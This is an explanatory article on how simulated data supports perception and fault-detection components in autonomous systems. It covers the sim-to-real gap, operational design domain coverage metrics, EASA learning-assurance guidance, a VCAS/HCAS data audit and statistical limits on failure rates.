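# Simulated training data and its coverage of operating conditions and rare faults in autonomous systems

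## How simulation supplies data to perception and fault-detection components

Self-driving cars, drones, aircraft, automated trains and robots rely on learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Perception components turn camera images, radar echoes or the distance readings of a lidar (a laser scanner) into a description of the surroundings, such as a box around each pedestrian. Fault-detection components use the machine's own signals, such as engine speed or motor current, to indicate whether a sensor, actuator, computer or program is faulty.

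Developers train and test perception and fault-detection components on recorded examples, but ordinary operation supplies very few examples of the situations that matter most. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of 6,391,012 miles of driving by the robotaxi company Waymo for difficult situations, such as debris on the road or a vehicle cutting in. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or about 0.03% of the total. The figure depends on what Waymo's engineers chose to look for, so it could easily leave out hazards that nobody thought of.

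Fault data is hard to collect from real vehicles. *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (Abboush, Knieke and Rausch, 2026) points out that car makers keep their test data confidential, that healthy recordings far outnumber faulty ones, and that deliberately introducing faults into a real vehicle can destroy it or injure the tester.

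A simulator can reproduce near-collisions and sensor failures as often as needed without putting anyone at risk. In *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2025) also cite low cost and unbiased labels as advantages, but they call the difference between synthetic and real data a major obstacle. Synthetic datasets can still contain few examples of adverse conditions. *RealDriveSim* (2025), a synthetic driving dataset of 133,780 frames, contains 6,343 sequences in normal conditions and 346 in adverse ones, which are about 5% of the total.

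### A simulated frame for a perception component

A simulation run starts with a scenario description. In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues distinguish abstract scenarios from concrete ones. An abstract scenario, such as "a road user blocks a level crossing as the train approaches", fits many different events. A concrete scenario specifies one setting and one course of events, so engineers can replay it exactly. Software can generate many concrete scenarios from one abstract scenario.

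Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Synth It Like KITTI*, carried out the remaining steps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their target was KITTI, a set of real recordings from a test car with cameras and a lidar. They built scenes from nine CARLA maps and varied the number of moving cars, parked cars and roadside objects such as bins and tables. CARLA's traffic moves rather uniformly by default, so they let simulated drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 30 km/h, follow as closely as 20 cm and make illegal U-turns. Some of these cars crashed and caused jams, but the team accepted the lost time to get more varied scenes.

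The sensor model is the program that then turns the scene into measurements. (Some developers instead use a world model, a learned generative model that produces sensor data or whole scenes.) CARLA's basic lidar traces a straight line along each laser beam and returns the first surface it meets, so the simulated beam stops at a car window that a real beam can pass through. Marcus and colleagues wrote a version that continues through glass, but it still failed on moving cars until they rebuilt the cars' shapes, because CARLA gives each one a crude outer shape made of a single material. The basic simulated beam also returns a reading whenever it hits an object, whereas real beams sometimes return nothing.

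Labeling then takes little extra work, since the simulator already stores the position and size of every object. However, CARLA stores wrong box sizes for some vehicle models and no boxes at all for cars that belong to the map itself. Even a geometrically correct label may not be the most useful one, because cars differ in size between regions and human annotators differ in how tightly they draw boxes. Marcus and colleagues therefore shortened their boxes by 0.2 m plus a quarter of the distance by which each box extended past the lidar points inside it, so a box that extended 1 m too far lost 0.45 m. They report that this adjustment was crucial for precise detection on real data.

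The last step saves the frame's lidar points, camera images and bounding boxes in KITTI's file format, so a detector trained on the simulated files can run on the real ones without conversion.

### A simulated fault recording

In simulation for fault detection, a model of the vehicle matters more than images of its surroundings. Engineers can connect the control program to that model in two ways. In software-in-the-loop (SIL) simulation, the control program runs on an ordinary computer. In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) simulation, it runs on the real controller hardware, which exchanges electrical or network signals with the simulated vehicle.

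Abboush and colleagues used hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) simulation. One real-time computer simulated a petrol engine, the powertrain, a driver and the surroundings. A second computer, connected to the first by a standard vehicle data cable, ran the engine's control program. The second computer was a prototyping unit used in place of a production controller, so the setup departs slightly from the definition of HIL.

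The engineers injected each fault into the signals passing between the two computers, without changing either model. In one run, the engine-speed sensor stuck at a fixed value ten seconds into the drive. The controller relied on this false reading, and the engine sped up from 750 to 2,300 revolutions per minute. The rig recorded throttle position, engine temperature, torque, engine speed, two pressures and vehicle speed as columns in a table. Because the engineers had chosen the fault, they could label the data without having to diagnose it.

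Such a label identifies the cause exactly, but the signals may not show the effect yet. When Abboush and colleagues dropped data packets from the accelerator-pedal sensor, engine and vehicle speed looked undisturbed at first, with large fluctuations only from 75 seconds onward. A label that switches to "faulty" at the moment of injection would therefore mark some apparently healthy data as faulty.

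The collection holds 50 recordings, of which two are fault-free, 18 have a single fault and 30 have two faults at once. In any working fleet, the great majority of recordings would be fault-free.

### Data for training and data for evaluation

That lopsided collection may still be good for training. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers often over-represent rare cases deliberately, because one error in a rare case can do as much harm as many errors in common ones. Training data mainly need to be complete, meaning that they cover every part of the domain in which the machine will work.

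An average error rate predicts performance in service only if the test data are representative, with conditions in the same proportions as in operation. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog, and that 1% of the pedestrians it meets are in fog. If half the pedestrians in the test set are in fog, the measured miss rate will be 16%, but the rate on the road would be about 2.3%. A representative test set of 1,000 pedestrians, however, would contain only about ten in fog, too few to measure the detector's miss rate in fog reliably. Evaluators therefore need enough rare cases to measure each one separately, and real frequencies with which to weight the results.

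Test data must also be independent of the training data. Abrecht and colleagues warn of leakage, in which almost identical images from one sequence end up in both sets and inflate the test score. The same can happen with fault recordings. Abboush and colleagues use 80% of their data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If a split like this assigns individual samples from a single recording to different sets, near-copies end up in both the training and test data.

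Using the same simulator for the training set and the test set adds a form of dependence between them that careful splitting can't remove, because both sets contain the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulator renders all car windows as opaque, a detector that relies on opaque windows to recognize cars will still do well on the test.

### Operating conditions, faults and triggering conditions

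The domain in which the machine will work is formally called its operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed the system. These include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road and traffic features.

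Abrecht and colleagues stress that an ODD can only be a coarse description. Nobody can list every texture, colour and angle of light, so two datasets may both include "rain at night" and have little else in common. Coverage, the share of defined conditions that a dataset contains, is therefore also a coarse measure. The difficulty of achieving full coverage varies by industry. Wild and colleagues think that engineers can model a closed metro system comprehensively, and can record a fixed railway line before service begins, but consider full coverage infeasible wherever the surroundings are open.

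A system can go wrong within its ODD with or without a defect. The stuck engine-speed sensor is a fault because something in the machine has malfunctioned. Abrecht and colleagues give an example without a defect, in which a car encounters a road sign that requires it to stop, but that type of sign was missing from its training data. The car may drive on even though its camera, computer and brakes all work. The sign is a triggering condition, an outside situation that makes a component fail although nothing in it is broken. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a slowly aging camera changes the images without ever clearly breaking. It still matters for simulation, because developers produce a triggering condition by changing the scene and a fault by changing the machine.

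Evidence about faults also depends on how real the fault was. Four types form a ladder:

| Type | Where the fault exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fault | Only in a simulator's model | A stuck sensor value on a HIL rig |
| Emulated fault | In software on a real machine | A program scales down one motor command in flight |
| Physical fault | In a part that someone has damaged or altered | A drone flies with a broken propeller fitted for the test |
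| Field fault | In a part that failed by itself in service | A propeller cracks during normal use |

The hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) example belongs on the lowest level even when the controller is real, because the engine and its sensor are still simulated with equations. Regulators already use the next level. The UN regulation on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, allows testers to induce errors artificially in a real car.

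More realistic methods of producing faults add real noise and side effects but give engineers less control. An engineer knows to the millisecond when a simulated fault began, while a mechanic who finds a cracked propeller may not know when the crack started. Results from a simulated fault carry over to a more realistic one only to the extent that the two are alike. For example, scaling down a motor command reproduces the lost thrust of a broken propeller but not the vibration of an unbalanced blade, and a detector may depend on that vibration.

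### The gap between simulation and reality

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real data, or behaviour, under the same conditions the simulation-to-reality gap. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) divides the part of this gap that comes from the scene into an appearance gap (texture, colour, lighting, reflectance) and a content gap (the number, class, placement, pose and scale of objects). *CARLA2Real* (2024) uses much the same division and describes the appearance gap in driving simulators as still substantial. Wild and colleagues cite experiments with German and American maps in which differences between training and test data in features such as lane width affected detection more than visual realism did, so better graphics will not necessarily help most.

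*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes other sources of the gap between simulation and reality, in the sensors, the machine and the people around it. Simulators often leave out lens flare or the spreading of lidar beams, and replace noise that depends on heat, motion and surface with a random error of fixed size. They also simplify friction, treat bending parts as rigid and rarely model the drop in battery voltage under load. Timing also differs, because real motors lag behind their commands and real networks delay or lose messages. Simulated humans mostly follow preset movements with a few basic reactions.

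The same catalogue lists wear and heat among the effects that simulators commonly omit. This omission may be tolerable for a perception component, but it is more of a problem for a fault detector because wear and heat cause many faults.

Developers have two main ways of dealing with the gap between simulated and real data. In calibration, engineers fit the simulator's parameters, such as friction or delay, to measurements from the real machine. This can only tune what the simulator already models, so if the simulator treats an arm as rigid, adjusting friction will not reproduce its bending. Domain adaptation instead changes the training so that a model built on one data source works on another. For example, *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation* (Acuna, Philion and Fidler, 2021) used labels from the CARLA simulator alone and tested the resulting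 model on real recordings. Such methods typically also use some unlabelled real data to adapt the model to real conditions. If those data contain no fog, they give little guidance about real fog.

Regulators have begun to ask manufacturers to document the limits of their simulations. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, and the session record on GlobalAutoRegs includes that amendment in the text submitted for adoption.

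Whether simulated data can cover what a machine meets in use depends on whether the simulator includes the relevant conditions and faults, whether it reproduces them accurately, and whether a model trained on the data works in reality. If nobody has modelled a cracked propeller, more runs will not produce one. CARLA included car windows but modelled them inaccurately, because its simulated lidar beams did not pass through them.

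A good answer to the second question does not settle the third. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, $|J_{sim} - J_{real}|$, which is the difference between a given control program's expected scores in the two. They argue that a program can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the inaccuracies. A program that fails equally badly in both environments has a performance gap of zero, so the real score has to be good as well as close to the simulated one. Measuring the real score takes real data on the conditions and faults for which such data is scarce.

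## Measuring how much of the operating conditions a dataset covers

To measure how much of an ODD a dataset covers, engineers first have to describe the ODD in terms they can count or measure. They can count grid cells, pairs of values or types of event, or they can measure how far a new situation lies from the recorded ones. The measured coverage can depend heavily on this choice. For example, one set of aircraft simulations covers 100% of the range of one input but only about 3% of the combinations of all its inputs.

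### Cells of a grid

The most direct method cuts the range of each ODD parameter into intervals, called bins, and treats every combination of bins as a cell. If $B_i$ is the set of bins for parameter $i$, the grid is $B_1 \times B_2 \times \dots \times B_n$, and coverage is

$$r = \frac{\text{cells that contain at least one data point}}{\text{cells in the grid}}$$

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to VCAS, an experimental neural network that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. The network has five inputs: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the network's previous advice. Dividing these inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively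 gives 55,296,000 cells.

The team then shrank the grid. They merged the nine values of the previous advice into one, because it doesn't describe where the aircraft are. They also merged all the intruder's vertical speeds, because the intruder always flew level in their simulations. That left 192,000 cells. Next they removed cells in which a near-collision seemed out of reach. Their own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so with $\tau$ seconds left it can come within 100 feet of a level intruder only if the altitude difference in feet is at most

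$$h_{max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)$$

With ten seconds left, for example, this rules out differences above about 630 feet. Finally, they removed the cells in which the two aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

The existing simulation data, 1.97 million rows, filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 cells that the team considers relevant to safety (2.62%). More than two thirds of the filled cells were outside the safety-relevant set. The low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage. The list of empty cells is more useful than the coverage score, since engineers can turn those cells into new scenarios.

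Stefani and colleagues call their reductions conservative, meaning that they discard no combination that matters for safety. This is convincing for the altitude limit, which follows from arithmetic, but less so for the intruder's vertical speed. The data contain no climbing or descending intruders, and keeping the 32 vertical-speed bins in the grid would have lowered coverage from 3.36% to about 0.1%. Removing cases where the aircraft are moving apart also assumes that neither will reverse direction.

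Bin width also affects the score. Halving it for all three remaining parameters would produce eight times as many cells, so the same data could score as little as an eighth of the original percentage. Readers can learn little from a coverage figure unless they also know the bins and exclusions used to calculate it.

### Pairs and triples of values

The number of combinations in a grid grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If a driving ODD has ten attributes, such as weather, light and road surface, with four possible values each, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. A simulator could still render a frame for each, but twenty attributes would give about 1.1 trillion combinations.

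Combinatorial coverage, also called t-way coverage, asks for less. It counts only combinations of $t$ values at a time. For $k$ attributes with $v$ values each,

$$C_t = \frac{\text{distinct combinations of } t \text{ values found in the data}}{\binom{k}{t}\, v^t}$$

Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 16 possible pairs of values, so the denominator for $t=2$ is 720. For $t=3$ it is $120 \times 64 = 7{,}680$. Each frame contains 45 pairs of values, so a developer needs at least 16 frames to include all 720, and in practice somewhat more because some pairs of values appear in more than one frame.

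Regulators have taken up the idea. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), expects developers to evaluate a trained model "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". This is sensible if most failures need only one or two conditions to coincide. The following four frames show what goes missing if a failure needs three:

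| Frame | Light | Road | Oncoming headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | No |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Yes |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Yes |
| 4 | Night | Wet | No |

All twelve pairs of values appear, so pairwise coverage is 100%, but four of the eight possible triples are missing. For example, no frame shows headlights on a wet road at night, when glare from the road is probably worst.

The same happens on a larger scale with ten attributes. Thirty frames contain at most $30 \times 120 = 3{,}600$ triples, so even if they include all 720 pairs, they leave out more than half of the 7,680 triples. They also contain only about 0.003% of the full combinations.

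### Situations and scenarios

A list of attributes doesn't describe events. "Night, wet road, two cars" fits both a quiet drive and a near-collision. Situation coverage therefore counts kinds of events or arrangements of road users, such as a vehicle cutting in:

$$C_{sit} = \frac{\text{listed situation types found in the data}}{\text{listed situation types}}$$

This formula gives a situation the same credit whether it appears once or ten thousand times. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, used a count with a cap instead:

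$$\text{Coverage}(s) = \frac{\min(n,\, c(s))}{n}$$

Here $c(s)$ is the number of training scenes with the same combination of situations as scene $s$, and $n$ is the number the developer considers enough. The team converted real driving data from the nuPlan dataset into graphs of lanes, crossings and vehicles, and searched them for nine patterns. In the Singapore data, the car was on a straight road in 116,838 scenes and on a roundabout in 287. If $n$ were 2,000 and each situation were counted separately, straight roads would score 1 and roundabouts about 0.14. When comparing the cities, the team set $n$ to the average count across all combinations. This makes $n$ depend on the dataset, when it should depend on how many examples a network needs to learn the situation.

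Braat and colleagues adapted their formula from De Gelder, Buermann and op den Camp, who proposed two measures in 2024. One is for how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the other for how much of the driving data the scenario categories cover. In their simplest form, these are

$$C_{ODD} = \frac{\text{parts of the ODD found in recorded scenarios}}{\text{parts of the ODD}}, \qquad C_{cat} = \frac{\text{driving data that fit some category}}{\text{all driving data}}$$

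If $C_{ODD}$ is low, the developer needs more data, while a low $C_{cat}$ means that cars are encountering things the catalogue lacks, so the developer needs a better catalogue.

Braat and colleagues didn't calculate $C_{cat}$, but their counts allow a rough estimate. The nine patterns matched all but 5,457 of the 179,144 Singapore scenes and all but 1,618 of the 72,480 Boston scenes, so they covered about 97% and 98% of the data. In one of the unmatched scenes, the car appears to be in a parking lot. However, broad categories make high scores easy to reach. "Straight road" alone matches about two thirds of the Singapore scenes, and a catalogue with the single category "driving" would score 100%. $C_{cat}$ is also not very informative for purely simulated data, because any scenario that engineers generate from the catalogue will fit it.

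Counting situations also requires finding them in the recordings. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), which presents a small neural network built to do the job. Researchers in a large US study of human driving had compiled a list of conflict types, such as turning across another vehicle's path, and *SCOUT* uses 68 of them. The data are 90,000 real scenes from a fleet of autonomous vehicles, each 5 to 15 seconds long.

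To train SCOUT, the team first labelled 10,000 scenes and used 8,000 of them to fine-tune a large vision-language model, which then labelled the other 80,000 scenes. They trained SCOUT to reproduce the large model's labels from features that the vehicle's perception software had already calculated, so it does not process the raw images. On the remaining 2,000 scenes that the team had labelled, SCOUT reached an average F1 score of 0.80, against 0.84 for the large model. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and a perfect score is 1.) SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, and the large model took 69.4.

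The "human" labels used to evaluate SCOUT came mostly from an automated tool that experts had designed, so the scores largely measure agreement between two programs. SCOUT's errors also matter more for coverage than an F1 of 0.80 suggests. About 21% of its detections of conflicts with turning vehicles were false alarms, and a single false alarm among 90,000 scenes is enough to mark a conflict type as covered when it never occurs in the data. SCOUT also depends on the perception software's features, so if that software misses a motorcycle, SCOUT may well miss the conflict with it.

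### Densities and distances

A grid cell is either filled or empty, and a point just across its border counts for nothing. Density estimates avoid this. A kernel density estimate places a small bump $K$ of width $h$ on each of the $N$ data points and averages them:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h(x - x_i)$$

Places inside the ODD where $\hat{f}$ is close to zero are gaps. The developer still has to choose the width of the bumps, which plays the same role as bin width in a grid, and very wide bumps will hide any gap.

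Stefani and colleagues point out weaknesses in two simpler geometric measures. One wraps the data in a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes, and counts everything inside as covered. A few points at the corners of the ODD would count as covering all of it, even with no data in the middle. The other draws a sphere around each data point and adds up the volumes, which can give a coverage above 100% when spheres overlap.

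All of this works for a handful of numbers like altitude and speed. It works much less well for camera images, and EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. Developers can instead compare images in a network's feature space, using the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that one of the network's inner layers calculates for an image $x$. A simple measure is the distance to the nearest training image:

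$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i) \rVert$$

A large distance suggests that the training data contain nothing similar. A small distance is harder to interpret. Stefani and colleagues warn that inputs with different meanings can end up close together in feature space, and similar inputs far apart. For example, a network trained in a simulator where wet roads look just like dark dry ones may give both nearly the same features. A real wet road would then be close to the training data in feature space, even though the data contained no realistic example of one.

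### Completeness and representativeness in learning assurance

EASA uses the term learning assurance for the steps a developer takes to show that a learned component's data, training and testing are sound. The concept paper is guidance and not yet law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency published its first formal proposal on AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes plans for a second in 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's outline of the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, names the concept paper as the basis for this work.

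The paper treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties and calls for test data to have both. To check completeness, a developer can divide the ODD into multidimensional boxes and count the data points in each, as in the grid method. To check representativeness, the developer compares the distribution of the data with the distribution the component will encounter in use. EASA sets no numerical pass mark for either property and expects case-by-case assessment using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

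A dataset rich in rare cases can be complete without being representative. Suppose an aircraft meets clear air on 90% of flights, rain on 7%, snow on 2% and fog on 1%, and a developer simulates 1,000 flights in each. The dataset is complete with respect to weather because it includes all four conditions, but a quarter of its flights are in fog, 25 times the real share. Conversely, if a condition occurs in only one flight in 10,000, a representative sample of 1,000 flights has about a 90% chance of being incomplete because it doesn't include that condition.

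The two requirements conflict more when each cell needs more points. The VCAS data left 74,415 of the 76,416 relevant cells empty. Adding one simulated point to each empty cell would enlarge the dataset by less than 4% and barely change its proportions, but one point can't show how often the network errs in that cell. Putting 100 points in every relevant cell would take about 7.6 million points, nearly four times the existing data, and the proportions would then mostly reflect the grid instead of real flying.

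EASA allows developers to fill gaps with synthetic data, but the test set for a safety-related component should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of safe flight. The paper makes an exception for surrogate models, networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity model, because that model is the right standard of comparison for them.

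### The audit of the HCAS and VCAS data

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), by the group that built the VCAS grid, checks representativeness. It also covers HCAS, a sister network that advises pilots to turn left or right. VCAS and HCAS are simplified research versions of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems intended for airliners.

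The data came from the group's earlier experiments in FlightGear, an open-source flight simulator. A program generated random encounters that began about 55 seconds before the two aircraft were closest. At about 30 seconds, the simulated aircraft began to follow the network's advice automatically, and the program recorded the network's inputs throughout. The team's own aircraft flew at one fixed speed in the HCAS runs, and only that aircraft manoeuvred in the VCAS runs.

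To check representativeness, the team needed a target distribution for each input. In their procedure, the preferred source is real flight data, followed by data from a trusted simulation, physical reasoning, and expert knowledge, in that order. For this demonstration, they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. For example, they assumed a bell curve for vertical speed because aircraft rarely climb or descend at extreme rates.

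They first tried the chi-squared test, which EASA suggests. It compares the observed count $Q_i$ in each of $k$ bins with the expected count $np_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(Q_i - np_i)^2}{np_i}$$

The test rejected every input, including the time to closest approach in the VCAS data, which was almost perfectly uniform, as it should have been. The reason is that $\chi^2$ grows with the number of samples $n$, so with a very large dataset even trivial differences become statistically significant. The team therefore switched to two measures of how large the difference is. One was Cramér's $V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n}$. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target $P$ and the data $Q$:

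$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The team proposed rating a KL divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a fail. The corresponding limits for $V$ were 0.1 and 0.4. The dataset with equal amounts of clear air, rain, snow and fog would fail, with a KL divergence of about 0.98.

| Network | Input | Assumed distribution | Bins filled | KL divergence | Reported $V$ |
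|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Altitude difference | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| VCAS | Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| VCAS | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS | Distance to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| HCAS | Bearing of intruder | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| HCAS | Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
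| HCAS | Intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| HCAS | Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Stefani and colleagues require every bin to contain data before they consider the divergences. One of the three VCAS inputs and three of the five HCAS inputs meet this requirement. The largest gap is in vertical speed, where more than a third of the bins are empty. Filled bins are not enough, however. The data for altitude difference span almost the whole range of ±2,800 feet, but most lie within 500 feet of zero, leaving much less data on either side of that band than the assumed bell curve requires.

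In the table, altitude difference, vertical speed and bearing fail on KL divergence but get "good" or "moderate" ratings on $V$. The team attributes this to empty bins, which increase KL divergence sharply. That can't be the main reason for bearing, because fewer than 1% of its bins are empty and they contribute only about 0.05 to its divergence of 1.12.

A more likely explanation is that the team scaled $V$ differently. When two distributions are close, $D_{KL}$ is about half of $V^2$, so the divergence of 0.0236 for distance to the intruder should correspond to a $V$ of about 0.22, ten times the reported value. The numbers fit if the team also divided $\chi^2$ by the number of bins minus one, and their discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom, which is equivalent. Without that extra division, $V$ for altitude difference would be about 1.7, and all four inputs that fail on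 KL divergence would also fail on $V$.

Whether the data fail the audit depends on the assumed targets. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the simulated data may be closer to real traffic than the assumed bell curve is. The audit can't show whether this is true, because it compared the data with an assumption. Records of real air traffic would be a better target.

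The audit also measured coverage one input at a time. Each VCAS input fills between 64% and 100% of its own bins, but the grid study found that the same kind of data fill only 3.36% of the joint cells. The studies used somewhat different ranges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the different ranges to explain.

### Operating conditions derived from data

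All these measures require someone to define the ODD first and then check the data against it. Other work starts from the data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes describing aviation ODDs through categories of data instead of scenarios. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calculates the boundary of the ODD from recorded states.

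Their method resembles a density estimate. Each recorded state $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them into

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - \alpha_i(x))$$

so that $\alpha(x)$ is high if $x$ is near at least one recorded state. A new state belongs to the derived ODD if $\alpha(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which the team chose so that about 10% of valid states held back from the calculation would fall outside. If developers also have examples of states that should be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bells until those states are excluded.

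The team tested this on 622,110 recorded VCAS states and 385,925 HCAS states. Since the intended ODD of both networks is known, they could check the result with a million test points. Half of these points were spread evenly over the ODD and a margin around it, and half lay close to recorded states. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid VCAS points and 46% of the valid HCAS points, because the simulations had never reached large parts of the ODD. The missing share of the ODD is probably larger than these figures suggest, since half the test points were chosen to be close to recorded states.

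The method handles holes in the data well. In another test, Christensen and colleagues left out one region of the VCAS data. A convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method wrongly included 4.2%, or 0.55% when it used points from the region as counterexamples.

As the team says, the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not what is safe. It includes any dangerous state in the recordings and excludes harmless states that nobody recorded. A dataset will also cover any ODD derived from it, so the derived ODD is useful for limiting where a machine may operate, but it can't serve as evidence that the data were sufficient.

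### Coverage and real errors

Every measure that starts from a list is blind to attributes that nobody listed. EASA has a word for the result. A "novelty" is a data point that lies inside the ODD as written, but would have been outside if the ODD had included one more parameter. Suppose a drone's ODD lists wind, light and rain but not dust. A dusty day then falls into an ordinary cell, perhaps one with thousands of samples, and coverage stays at 100%. Real recordings can at least reveal that something doesn't fit, as the parking lot did, but simulated ones contain only what somebody has modelled. (Estimating how many types of event remain unseen is a problem for statistics.)

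The counting formulas also have no term for realism. A simulated frame of rain at night fills the cell for that condition even if the wet road reflects nothing. In a grid of faults, a badly modelled sensor failure counts as much as an accurate one. Feature-space distances can help when simulated images lie far from real ones, but only if the developer has real images of that condition to compare.

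Even a realistic sample in every cell wouldn't show that the component works. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a filled cell shows only that someone tested under those conditions. They compare this with software testing, where running a faulty line of code exposes the fault only if it corrupts the program's state and the corruption then reaches the output. A full grid can therefore support a safety case, but it doesn't measure the error rate.

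Whether better coverage actually goes with fewer errors is an empirical question, and Braat and colleagues did test something close to it. They trained a trajectory planner, which predicts the path a car should take, on the Singapore data and tested it on Boston. For each test scene they calculated a competence score:

$$\text{Competence}(s) = \text{Coverage}(s) \cdot (1 - \text{Complexity}(s))$$

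Complexity depended on the variety of objects in the scene, the number of obstacles, the car's own speed, and the number, type and closeness of other road users. Scenes with higher competence scores had slightly smaller errors. The correlations, which ranged from −0.087 to −0.103 across four error measures, were statistically significant but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in error. The share of badly wrong paths rose between the lowest scores and the middle ones, then fell.

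This is weak support for coverage measures. The score combines coverage with complexity, and the team didn't report a correlation for coverage alone, so the result may partly reflect the planner doing worse in crowded scenes. The study used real data and tested a planner, so the result may not apply to perception components trained in simulation.

However, this may not have been a fair test of coverage, because nine patterns describe driving very coarsely. For example, they don't record which side of the road people drive on. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so a Boston intersection could count as well covered even if the planner had trained only on similar intersections in Singapore.

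## What statistics and learning theory say about rare and unseen events

Statistical methods, unlike a coverage score, can put an upper limit on a component's failure rate after a series of successful runs and estimate how often a machine will encounter something new. Learning theory gives upper limits on the error of a model trained on one source of data and used on another. All of these results depend on where the data came from, which makes them harder to apply to simulated data.

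### What a clean record proves

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ in each independent run. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If a given $p$ makes that chance smaller than 5%, an engineer who has seen $n$ clean runs can rule out that $p$ with 95% confidence. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. A detector that finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 simulated runs therefore has a miss rate below about 0.1%.

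This limit applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. If 30 of the 3,000 runs were in fog, the limit for fog alone is about 10%. The runs must also be independent, so 3,000 consecutive frames from one simulated drive provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate runs.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to road testing, calculating how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers. In 2013, those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

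| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

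A hundred cars was more than any fleet they knew of at the time. A larger fleet shortens the years but not the miles.

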